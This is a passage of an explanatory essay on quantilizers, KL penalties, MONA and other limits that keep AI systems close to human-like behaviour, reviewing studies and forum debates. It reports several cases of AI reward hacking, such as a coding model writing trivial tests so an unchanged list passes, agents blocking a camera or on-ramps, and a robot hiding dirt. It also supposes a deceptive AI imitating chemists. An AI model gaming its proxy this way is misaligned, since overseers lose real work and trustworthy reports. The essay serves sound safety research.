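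It is hard to credit reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the base model's distribution, much as AlphaZero's puzzles gave grandmasters ideas they had seldom considered. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers stays ahead of its base model at every k they tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave very uneven results in Cai and colleagues' study. It tripled one Qwen3 model's pass@256 on AIME 2025, from 12.2% to 36.7%, and cut a Llama model's on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 36.7%. Each test has only 30 problems, but such large changes in both directions suggest that few training runs had results near the average of −0.5.

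Hundreds of failed attempts don't prove that a base model lacks a method, either. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that a model tends to stick to one strategy for each problem. When its first answers were all wrong, the model solved more problems if it was told to use another strategy it already had than if it made the same number of attempts with its usual one. A training method based on this idea solved 26% of initially unsolved problems, compared with 17% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Such an instruction broadens a quantilizer's base distribution where it is too narrow, which may recover some of the lost benefit without lowering q.

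### From small open models to stronger systems

For open models of up to 32 billion parameters on checkable problems, most of the current gain from training is within what the starting model could already do. This share is 98% or more of solved problems in Wu and colleagues' main comparisons, 89% in *AuXSpec* and about four fifths of the gain in the curriculum study. The controlled experiment is an exception, but it used problems designed to be beyond the starting model's ability.

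How much of this is within the human-like range is less certain, because many of the starting models had learned from other AI systems, and developers now include machine-written text in pretraining. A strange method that one model discovers can enter the next model's training text and become an ordinary option in its base distribution. In tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama base models, which are closer to a test of human text, most of the gain was also within range, but these tests cannot separate the influence of human writing from that of machine-written text.

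The estimates also assume a generous number of attempts. A problem that the starting model solves once in 5,000 attempts counts as within range in a test that allows 8,192, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would solve it at most 2% of the time. An answer that took the model a million attempts would be within range in principle but out of reach for nearly any practical purpose. A quantilizer that produced it reliably would have a limit on harm of 1,000,000k.

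None of these studies covers a frontier model, and the leading companies don't appear to have published pass@k curves for their base and trained models. We therefore don't know how often the base versions of the systems behind 2026's mathematical discoveries would have found the same proofs. Reinforcement learning may also matter more as total compute grows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute for a 20-million-parameter model increased. But extra pretraining sometimes improved pass@16 more, and results from a model that small are weak evidence about the largest ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model raised pass@32 as well as pass@1, so its effect may depend on when it begins.

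On longer tasks, trained models could go far outside the base model's range even if training only makes familiar steps more reliable. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how few steps need to change. They let the base model write each answer but inserted the trained model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) wherever it differed from the base model's. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME problems, where training had raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement with no other changes.

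Suppose a task has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. The model then completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time, although every step is one that the base model would normally take. A quantilizer that chose the whole plan at once with q = 0.01 would succeed at most 0.27% of the time.

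If a checker could grade each step as the system completed it, three attempts per step would be enough to match the trained model. But as in chess, limiting each step leaves the whole sequence almost unrestricted, so keeping the benefit on long tasks would require giving up nearly all of the guarantee about the plan.

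## When the objective is flawed: what the restriction saves

In Go and in formal proofs, the score is the goal or very close to it, so a system that gives up the highest-scoring option usually loses real value. Most other objectives are proxies, so each option has a proxy value, which the system can calculate, and a true value, which includes everything the designers care about. The search ranks options by proxy value. If the top option has a low true value, excluding it loses nothing and may prevent harm.

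The rare timetable scores 100 extra operations a month, while a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks plans worth 40, so the restriction appears to lose 60 operations. But if the rare timetable does hidden damage that makes its true value −50, unrestricted search would leave the hospital 90 operations a month worse off than the quantilizer. If 100 and −50 are the only possible true values and the other scores are accurate, the restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of −50 is above 40%.

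Exploiting a flawed objective may earn only a slightly higher proxy score than doing the task properly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written programs for a simulated cleaning robot in 20 room layouts. One program hides any dirt it finds, and the other takes it to the bin. Hiding the dirt earns an average proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while binning it earns a proxy score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. A system that maximized the proxy would hide the dirt to gain 0.1 points. Restricting the system to human-like cleaning would prevent this, as long as the people the restriction was based on rarely hid dirt.

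### Quantilizers on three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed proxies.

| Task | Proxy | True goal | Human demonstrations | What the full optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | How far the robot leans forward | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
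| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy value and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction, with cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.01. Carey then compared the quantilizers with a policy trained to imitate all the demonstrations and with a full optimizer trained to maximize the proxy.

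In all three tasks, the optimizers scored high on the proxy and low on the true goal, and the quantilizers beat them on the true goal. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation, so staying close to human behaviour prevented the gaming there, but searching within that limit didn't improve the results.

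One likely reason is a shortage of data. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer had about 38 Hopper demonstrations to learn from, but only nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. The proxy also suited Hopper. People whose robots leaned further forward tended to do better, so selecting for lean also selected for skill, until the full optimizer made the robot lean so far that it fell over.

Unlike the k/q limit on hidden harm, Carey's guarantee on total value requires unmeasured value (the true value minus the proxy value) to be bounded above. An option's true value can exceed its proxy value by at most some fixed amount, though it can fall far below it. Video Pinball meets this condition because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. Hopper, the task where the quantilizers did best, doesn't meet it, so the guarantee didn't apply there.

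If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either unrestricted search or imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. If a timetable's hidden harm could never exceed the value of five operations a month, choosing the timetable that scores 100 would guarantee at least 95, compared with imitation's average of 11. The hospital would then have no reason to restrict the search.

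*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on these results, argues that an upper limit on unmeasured value is unrealistic for an AI with a fully general task, because its actions could do enormous good or enormous harm. The limit may be reasonable for narrower tasks where slightly better than human performance is enough and people have written down or demonstrated everything important. The post leaves open whether any very important task fits this description.

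### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Designers usually choose a proxy because it matches the goal in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as a measure that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimizes the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

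In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to minimize total commuting time, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy follows a common model of human driving. An unrestricted system learned to block the highway's on-ramps with its cars. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, but everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

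The other proxies had similar gaps. In a simulated epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. In a simulation of diabetes patients, it put the price of insulin ahead of the patients' health. A robot that waters tomatoes was rewarded for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared to be watered. For a chatbot, the proxy was a small model that predicts human preferences, and a larger one served as the true goal.

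Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems with two kinds of penalty. An action penalty discourages unusual actions in each situation, so it resembles a step restriction. A situation penalty also discourages entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches, which is closer to a plan restriction. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Unrestricted search on the proxy | Action penalty | Situation penalty | Training on the true reward | Share of gain kept with situation penalty |
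|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | – | – |

Unrestricted search on the proxy did worse than the base policy in every task, so it can't serve as the upper end of the scale. The last column instead uses training on the true reward, which designers can't do if they don't know how to write that reward down. The 124% for tomato watering means this training fell short of the best possible result.

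The restricted systems lost nothing compared with what the designers could have built, but they lost about a sixth of the gain in traffic and insulin and nearly nine tenths in the epidemic compared with a system that had a perfect objective. This loss comes partly from the restriction and partly from the flawed proxy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The insulin task shows how a step restriction can fail. A system that gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The action penalty either failed to prevent this or was so strong that it also prevented any improvement. The situation penalty avoided the problem because dangerous glucose levels were unusual. Chess programs don't have this problem, because their score has no hidden harm that could build up over many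 moves.

These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the table shows only whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. Designers who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

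where χ² is the average of P(a)/D(a) − 1 over the system's own choices. For a quantilizer making a single choice, every selected option has P(a)/D(a) = 1/q, so χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy values follow a bell curve, the formula gives the correlation needed to guarantee that the quantilizer does no worse than imitation.

| Cut-off q | Average proxy gain, in standard deviations | Correlation needed for the guarantee |
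|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

A harder search therefore needs a much better proxy. Unlike Carey's guarantee, this one doesn't require an upper limit on unmeasured value, but the designer has to know the correlation. It also allows for the worst case, whereas if the proxy and true values jointly follow a bell curve, any positive correlation makes the quantilizer better than imitation on average.

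### Flaws within the human-like range

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes language models towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where its scores become unreliable. A restriction to human-like options helps avoid these errors. But a scorer can also be badly wrong about ordinary outputs, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In one of Wahi's examples, a change to a model's instructions made it use the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. People also repeat an examiner's favourite phrases, so a restriction to human-like answers would hardly prevent this.

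In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues used a robot experiment to measure how much harm a flawed scorer does when the options themselves stay ordinary. A fixed robot policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The team ran 60 task set-ups ten times each, with an accurate simulator and with three flawed ones. The flaws were random errors in predicted object positions and a simulated arm that responded too strongly or too weakly.

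| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Attempts that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With the flawed simulators, the robot kept about half of the improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of the reduction in safety violations. Restricting it to the policy's own proposals couldn't guarantee much safety, because the policy already broke a safety rule in a tenth of its attempts. Best-of-75 selection can make a harmful proposal up to 75 times as likely, and the robot made up to 40 such selections per attempt.

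On some tasks, more search made the results worse. When the simulator got positions wrong, the rate of safe completion on a soda-handover task fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts. Their count of individual decisions is firmer evidence. When they reused saved proposals and chose only among movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

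*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, where true quality first rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. The paper shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, and that selecting less aggressively reduces the damage. Khattar and colleagues similarly chose at random among the 75 proposals, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. At the best setting for each flaw, safe completion rose by more than four percentage points for the two faulty arms, but by only 1.3 points for the position errors. A designer who didn't know which flaw the simulator had would struggle to choose the setting.

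### MONA: training on what the overseer can foresee

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a Google DeepMind training method that limits which plans training reinforces (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that happens afterwards, so a system can learn a long plan that leads to high reward for reasons nobody understands. In MONA, each step gets credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, made without seeing the later outcome. An early step that sets up a later reward therefore gets no extra credit unless the overseer expects that reward and approves of it.

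In the main experiment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for the solution, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later success.

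After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was cheating. On a problem that asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, which earned the full mark of 1 for passing the tests, but it would fail on any unsorted list. The MONA system's program sorted the list. The cheat gained only 0.016 points over sorting, which would also have passed the ten tests but takes eight more characters.

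Farquhar and colleagues trained each method ten times. Ordinary training produced the higher observed score, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. The model was already good at such problems, so the team initially told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The result may therefore not carry over exactly to normal training.

In a simpler experiment, a simulated agent on a small grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. The observed score is one point per box, while the true score is one point for the first box and minus one for the second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's released data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour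 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. Ignoring a small penalty per move, ordinary training therefore averaged about 1.9 points on the observed score and 0.08 on the true score, while MONA averaged about 1.0 on both.

The overseer in that experiment had perfect foresight, because the team calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had to learn from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the failures probably come from too little training and can't show how much an imperfect overseer reduces performance.

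How much MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would lose nothing if the overseer had perfect foresight. If the overseer can only predict how well an expert would do after each step, MONA still earns at least as much observed reward as imitating the expert. A real overseer would fail to see the point of some excellent plans. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

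In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that the method gives up incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, and call this "likely a worthwhile trade for sufficiently superhuman systems". They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They think the choice depends on how much good or harm unfamiliar plans could do, and on how likely a system is to learn helpful or harmful ones.

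MONA limits a system to plans whose benefits people can foresee, including many they wouldn't have come up with themselves. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, and the system may explain an unfamiliar step before the overseer judges it. Like a rule that planners must approve each timetable, MONA would allow the hospital's eleven-day cycle but probably not the four thousand start times. A quantilizer would rarely choose either if planners seldom drew up such timetables, so MONA may lose less of the benefit.

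MONA's protection is also different because it doesn't cap how often the system takes an unusual action. A single step can still be a cheat that looks good to the overseer. In some runs of the programming experiment, for example, the system wrote a program that listed the right answer for each test. A harmful plan could also consist of steps that each look best to the overseer at the time.

### When the imitator cannot rule an action out

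A quantilizer or a KL penalty usually measures distance from a model of human behaviour, because nobody has the exact probabilities of what people would do. A system can therefore stay close to the model and still behave very differently from people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this is especially likely in new situations.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Once something happens that is simple to describe and has never happened before, some policy will score almost as high as any policy could while having only a small total KL divergence from the imitator. The limit on this divergence depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the event, the objective and the target score, but not on how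 carefully the people behaved or how long the policy runs.

Suppose a hospital is about to use a robot surgeon for the first time. One explanation of the planners' records is that the planners will go on planning as before. Another is that they will plan as before until the robot arrives and then do whatever maximizes the score. Both fit the records equally well because the records contain no robot. The second needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it less weight but can't rule it out. A system that adopts the second explanation as its policy incurs a KL penalty once, for the switch, and can then maximize the score with almost no further penalty.

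More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

How much this matters depends on the length of the extra program. If it takes 100 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about 1 in 10^30. A quantilizer that chose a whole plan at once with q = 0.01 would practically never select it. A KL penalty could allow it, because 100 bits correspond to a divergence of 69 nats, and a language model allowed to diverge by 0.001 nats per word could reach that total after 69,000 words. The theorem is therefore a more serious objection to a loose penalty over a long period than to a strict limit on whole plans.

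Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a student in a conversation, and a system trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher earned up to one point for each student reply, depending on how positive an automatic scorer rated it. The team capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 for the whole conversation.

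With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also replied with nothing, which the scorer rated neutral and gave half a point, and the short turns left room for more replies. With a cap of 10, the teacher did this less consistently. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and later silence added very little. In longer conversations, the teacher was silent in at least as large a share of its turns, although its average divergence per word was lower.

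Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and rated the untrained teacher above the one trained with a cap of 10 in 85% of cases, and above the one trained with a cap of 20 in 89%. A tight cap therefore didn't prevent training from making the teacher worse.

A divergence of 10 lets a system always behave in a way that its base distribution produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers stay silent throughout a conversation less often than that. If so, the system was further from human behaviour than the cap suggests. This is plausible, but they didn't count real conversations. They also acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of their argument, because Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator and silence was a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its high score.

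The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives a drastic timetable a 5% chance and another gives it none, the imitator gives it none, and the missing 5% becomes the chance of asking a person what to do. If the correct explanation is among those kept, which is very likely with suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Limiting how far a system diverges from the imitator then also limits how far it diverges from the person.

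People have to remain available to answer the requests. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is guaranteed to be finite, so requests become rarer over time, but the decline may be slow. Under this guarantee, the probability could fall only slightly faster than 1 divided by the cube root of the number of decisions, which is still about 1% after a million decisions. Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it.

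The remedy also enforces the original restriction more strictly. The system therefore loses any excellent action that a person would never take, and also unfamiliar actions that a person might have taken but the imitator is unsure about. Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

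## Why the loss is small in some cases and large in others

A decently superhuman system may be close to the best possible one in some fields and far below it in others. Passing up AlphaGo's move 37 would probably have sacrificed almost no benefit, while keeping Voyager's familiar layout gave up about nine tenths of the simulated gain for most kinds of gravitational-wave signal. People would almost never have chosen the better option in either case, so how rarely they would choose it can't by itself explain the difference.

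### How value is spread among rare options

Suppose the timetables planners might draw up have values that follow a bell curve. The top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth average 4.9. If unrestricted search finds timetables as good as the top millionth, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps 54% of the gain. Going from the top 1% to the top millionth less than doubles the benefit and makes the protection 10,000 times weaker.

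Value can also follow a Pareto law, in which the chance of exceeding a value x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. With an exponent α of 2, options worth at least twice as much are a quarter as common. The average value of the top fraction q is then

mean × q^(−1/α),

which is 10 times the mean for the top 1% and 1,000 times for the top millionth. The same quantilizer now keeps 9/999 of the gain, or 0.9%. It still does well by ordinary standards, because it is ten times as good as imitation. A long tail of valuable options makes restricted search more useful and the restriction more expensive at the same time.

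Returns to inventions look much more like the Pareto case. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top 10% of inventions accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the sample. If returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation a quarter of the mean, the top 10% would account for only 14%.

But distributions with different shapes can produce these percentages. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The table gives average values as multiples of the mean, and the last column applies if unrestricted search reaches the level of the top millionth.

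| How value is spread | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top millionth | Share of gain kept at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation a quarter of the mean | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 54% |
| Lognormal, top 10% hold 48% of value | 4.8 | 14 | 214 | 6% |
| Pareto, top 10% hold 48% | 4.8 | 23 | 12,000 | 0.2% |
| Lognormal, top 10% hold 93% | 9.3 | 67 | 23,000 | 0.3% |
| Pareto, top 10% hold 93% | 9.3 | 86 | 650,000 | 0.01% |

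Under the Pareto law, the same concentration repeats at every level. If the top tenth of options holds 48% of the total value, the top hundredth holds 48% of that, and so on. Under the lognormal distribution, the concentration weakens higher up, so the rarest options add much less than they do under the Pareto law.

Economists disagree about which distribution best fits the values of the most valuable inventions. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked the owners of German patents from 1977 what their patents were worth, and the lognormal appeared to fit better than the Pareto law. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agreed that the lognormal describes inventions as a whole but found a fatter tail at the top. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 for financial returns and 3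 to 5 for the number of later patents that cite an invention.

A Pareto law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. Real returns can't be infinite, but the average of a sample keeps rising as the sample grows, because a single invention can be worth more than all the others combined. With ten times as many inventions, the best one is typically about 27 times as valuable if the exponent is 0.7, but only 1.8 times as valuable if it is 4.

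Even so, these figures overstate what a search could gain, because an AI can select only for value it can predict. Suppose half the variation in the logarithm of an invention's value is predictable and the rest is luck. In the table's first lognormal row, the top millionth by predicted value would then be worth 52 times the mean instead of 214 times, and the share of the gain kept would rise from 6% to 12%.

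The most profitable inventions are also not always the strangest. IESE's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* (2026) describes research in which only 9% of technological breakthroughs were also economic ones. In one example, only four later patents in a decade cited a Coca-Cola patent for adding bubbles to drinks as a machine dispenses them, but it ranked in the top 1% of its class for economic value because Coca-Cola could sell the invention everywhere. A search among familiar inventions might well find something similar. Hundreds of later patents cited a small company's patent on wearable health monitors, but it earned the company little. Financial data may understate the importance of unusual inventions if the goal is to benefit society rather than to make a profit.

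In *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (2025), Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin studied what firms built on top of the web and mobile phones. Incremental inventions brought small, fairly dependable gains to many firms. Novel inventions rarely succeeded but created the most value in total. A base distribution covering only cautious firms would exclude most of that value, but one covering all firms would include it, since people made the novel inventions too.

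A restriction can lose much of the benefit even without a long tail if there are enough possible options. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that an economy can grow exponentially when the values of ideas have thin tails, if the number of ideas to try grows combinatorially. Suppose a design can include or leave out each of 100 ingredients, which allows about 10^30 designs. If their values are independent and follow a bell curve, the best design is about 11.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a random choice from the top 1% achieves on average only 23% of that gain. No computer could test every design, but a search that exploited regularities among them might achieve part of that gain.

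A long tail in the scores can also come from errors. Suppose true values follow a bell curve, but one timetable in 10,000 triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score regardless of its true value. The top 1% by score still have an average true value 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the top 1 in 10,000 are all timetables with faulty scores and are no better than average. A forum discussion, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, considers discarding the highest scores for this reason. One contributor replies that if designers knew exactly how value and error were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always choose the option there, but a small mistake about the error distribution can change that percentile a lot.

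### Restricting steps and restricting plans

As in chess, a limit on each step is far looser than the same limit on the whole plan. Setting q = 0.1 at each of 20 steps can make a plan up to 10^20 times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing, while setting q = 0.1 for the whole plan can make it at most ten times as likely.

The step restriction also gains more than a restriction on whole plans. Suppose each of 20 steps adds an independent amount of value that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting the top tenth at every step gains an average of 1.75 per step, or 35 in total. The values of whole plans have a standard deviation of only √20, or about 4.5, because good and bad steps partly cancel out, so selecting the top tenth of plans gains an average of 7.8.

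| Restriction | Average gain | Highest multiple of a plan's human probability |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 on the whole plan | 7.8 | 10 |
| q = 0.89 at each step | 4.2 | 10 |
| q = 0.1 at each step | 35 | 10^20 |
| q = 6 × 10^−15 on the whole plan | 35 | 2 × 10^14 |

Under the same limit on a plan's probability, selecting whole plans gains nearly twice as much as selecting steps (7.8 against 4.2). Selecting whole plans can also achieve a gain of 35 under a limit over 500,000 times as strict as the limit for selecting steps. But it takes far more computation, because choosing the best of 10 options at each step requires only 200 candidate steps, while reaching a similar value by drawing whole plans would require about 2 × 10^14 plans. Designers who restrict steps therefore accept a weaker guarantee partly because the stronger one is impractical.

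How much the weaker guarantee matters depends on whether the harm comes from individual steps or from a combination of them. If each step causes harm independently of the others, the step restriction allows at most ten times the human harm at each step, and therefore at most ten times in total. The factor of 10^20 applies when the harm comes from a particular combination of steps, as with the slightly low doses in the insulin simulation. Designers would need to know that harms don't combine in this way before relying on the factor of ten.

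### Whether the machine can take a human route

Restricting a machine to human-like options can make it fail at a task that people find easy and that it could otherwise do. In *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person would. If it learns to imitate a person filling in the grid, it will usually make mistakes, because it can't reproduce the reasoning behind the person's entries.

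Suppose a puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator fills each one correctly 80% of the time. It completes the puzzle about once in 70,000 attempts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 700 attempts. The designers could lower q to 1/70,000, but they would give up most of their protection to solve a puzzle that many people can solve quickly.

Softer penalties solve the puzzle more often, but the AI may then solve it in a very inhuman way. Taylor's post describes a family of penalties based on the Rényi divergence,

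R_m = (1/(m − 1)) × log Σ P(a)^m D(a)^(1 − m),

where P(a) is the system's probability for an option, D(a) is the base distribution's, and m sets how heavily the penalty weighs the largest departures. As m approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As m grows without limit, it depends only on the largest ratio P(a)/D(a), and the best system is a quantilizer. At m = 0, the system can put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring option without any penalty, as long as it leaves a tiny amount on every other option. The designers can therefore choose any point between a quantilizer and almost unrestricted search, but no setting gives the AI the human method it lacks.

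Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, gives a starker example in *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital, a former online reference site. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By most natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Always failing gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0, while stacking slowly gives an infinite one because the person never does it. No quantilizer would stack the blocks slowly either, however small its cut-off, although anyone would be happy for the robot to do so.

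Christiano's remedy, which Taylor also suggests for Sudoku, is for the person to work in a way the machine can copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this as a game with an evaluator that tries to tell the person's work from the AI's. The AI tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the AI but must still complete the task. In the block example, the person could start stacking slowly enough for the robot to copy.

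In this game, the AI can do only what it and the person can both do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the combination can't move. It therefore recovers losses caused by the AI's weaknesses, but not those caused by the person's.

Designers can widen the range of options further by taking the base distribution from a person working with AI tools. Christiano suggests that one AI could handle a robot's basic movements while a person directs it, and a second AI could learn from the pair. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he describes repeating this kind of process, with several copies of the current AI overseeing the training of the next, and by the end the person's role is minimal. Each repetition adds options but also makes the trusted source less human, so the safety of the result depends on every earlier AI having been trustworthy.

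Yudkowsky thinks the Sudoku problem is widespread. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so nobody can put the rest into a training set. He concludes that training a powerful system entirely on what people write would be difficult and probably impossible. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that recent progress in language models had raised the chance of such systems being economically competitive to about 50%. The later pass@k results partly support him, since base models could usually solve the same problems as their trained versions given enough attempts. A model can also fill the gaps in what people wrote with its own reasoning, so it need not follow theirs at every step.

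### Whether likely actions can produce unlikely achievements

A randomly chosen chemist is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe or to solve a major open problem in quantum chemistry. A system that imitates chemists will probably do neither. Lowering q raises the limits on both probabilities by the same factor.

A lower q can still be worthwhile if people are much more likely to produce the achievement than the catastrophe. Suppose a chemist would solve the problem in one attempt out of a billion and cause a catastrophe in one out of a trillion. With q set to one in a billion, a quantilizer could solve the problem every time, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If both events had a probability of one in a billion, that limit would rise to 100% and guarantee nothing. Nobody can measure such small probabilities in people, and an imitation model is least reliable for such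 rare outputs. Its rarest outputs might resemble those of a deceptive AI that writes like a chemist, rather than any chemist's work.

In the forum discussion about trimming quantilizers, another contributor accepts that the method works for jobs such as stacking blocks, but argues that curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI lies outside normal human behaviour. The designers would be asking for an unlikely result while allowing only likely actions. The contributor adds that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is very different from a 99th-percentile plan. If the actions' values are independent and follow a bell curve, the chain is 23 standard deviations better than the average plan, and a person would match it about once in 10^119 attempts. An AI can therefore achieve something extraordinary through fairly ordinary actions, but its designers no longer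 have a useful guarantee about the whole plan.

#### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because he expects the best plans to rely on facts that people don't know. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone in the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even if they saw an exact blueprint of one, they wouldn't expect it to work until someone explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. A quantilizer based on their ideas would practically never choose an air conditioner at any cut-off that gave useful protection.

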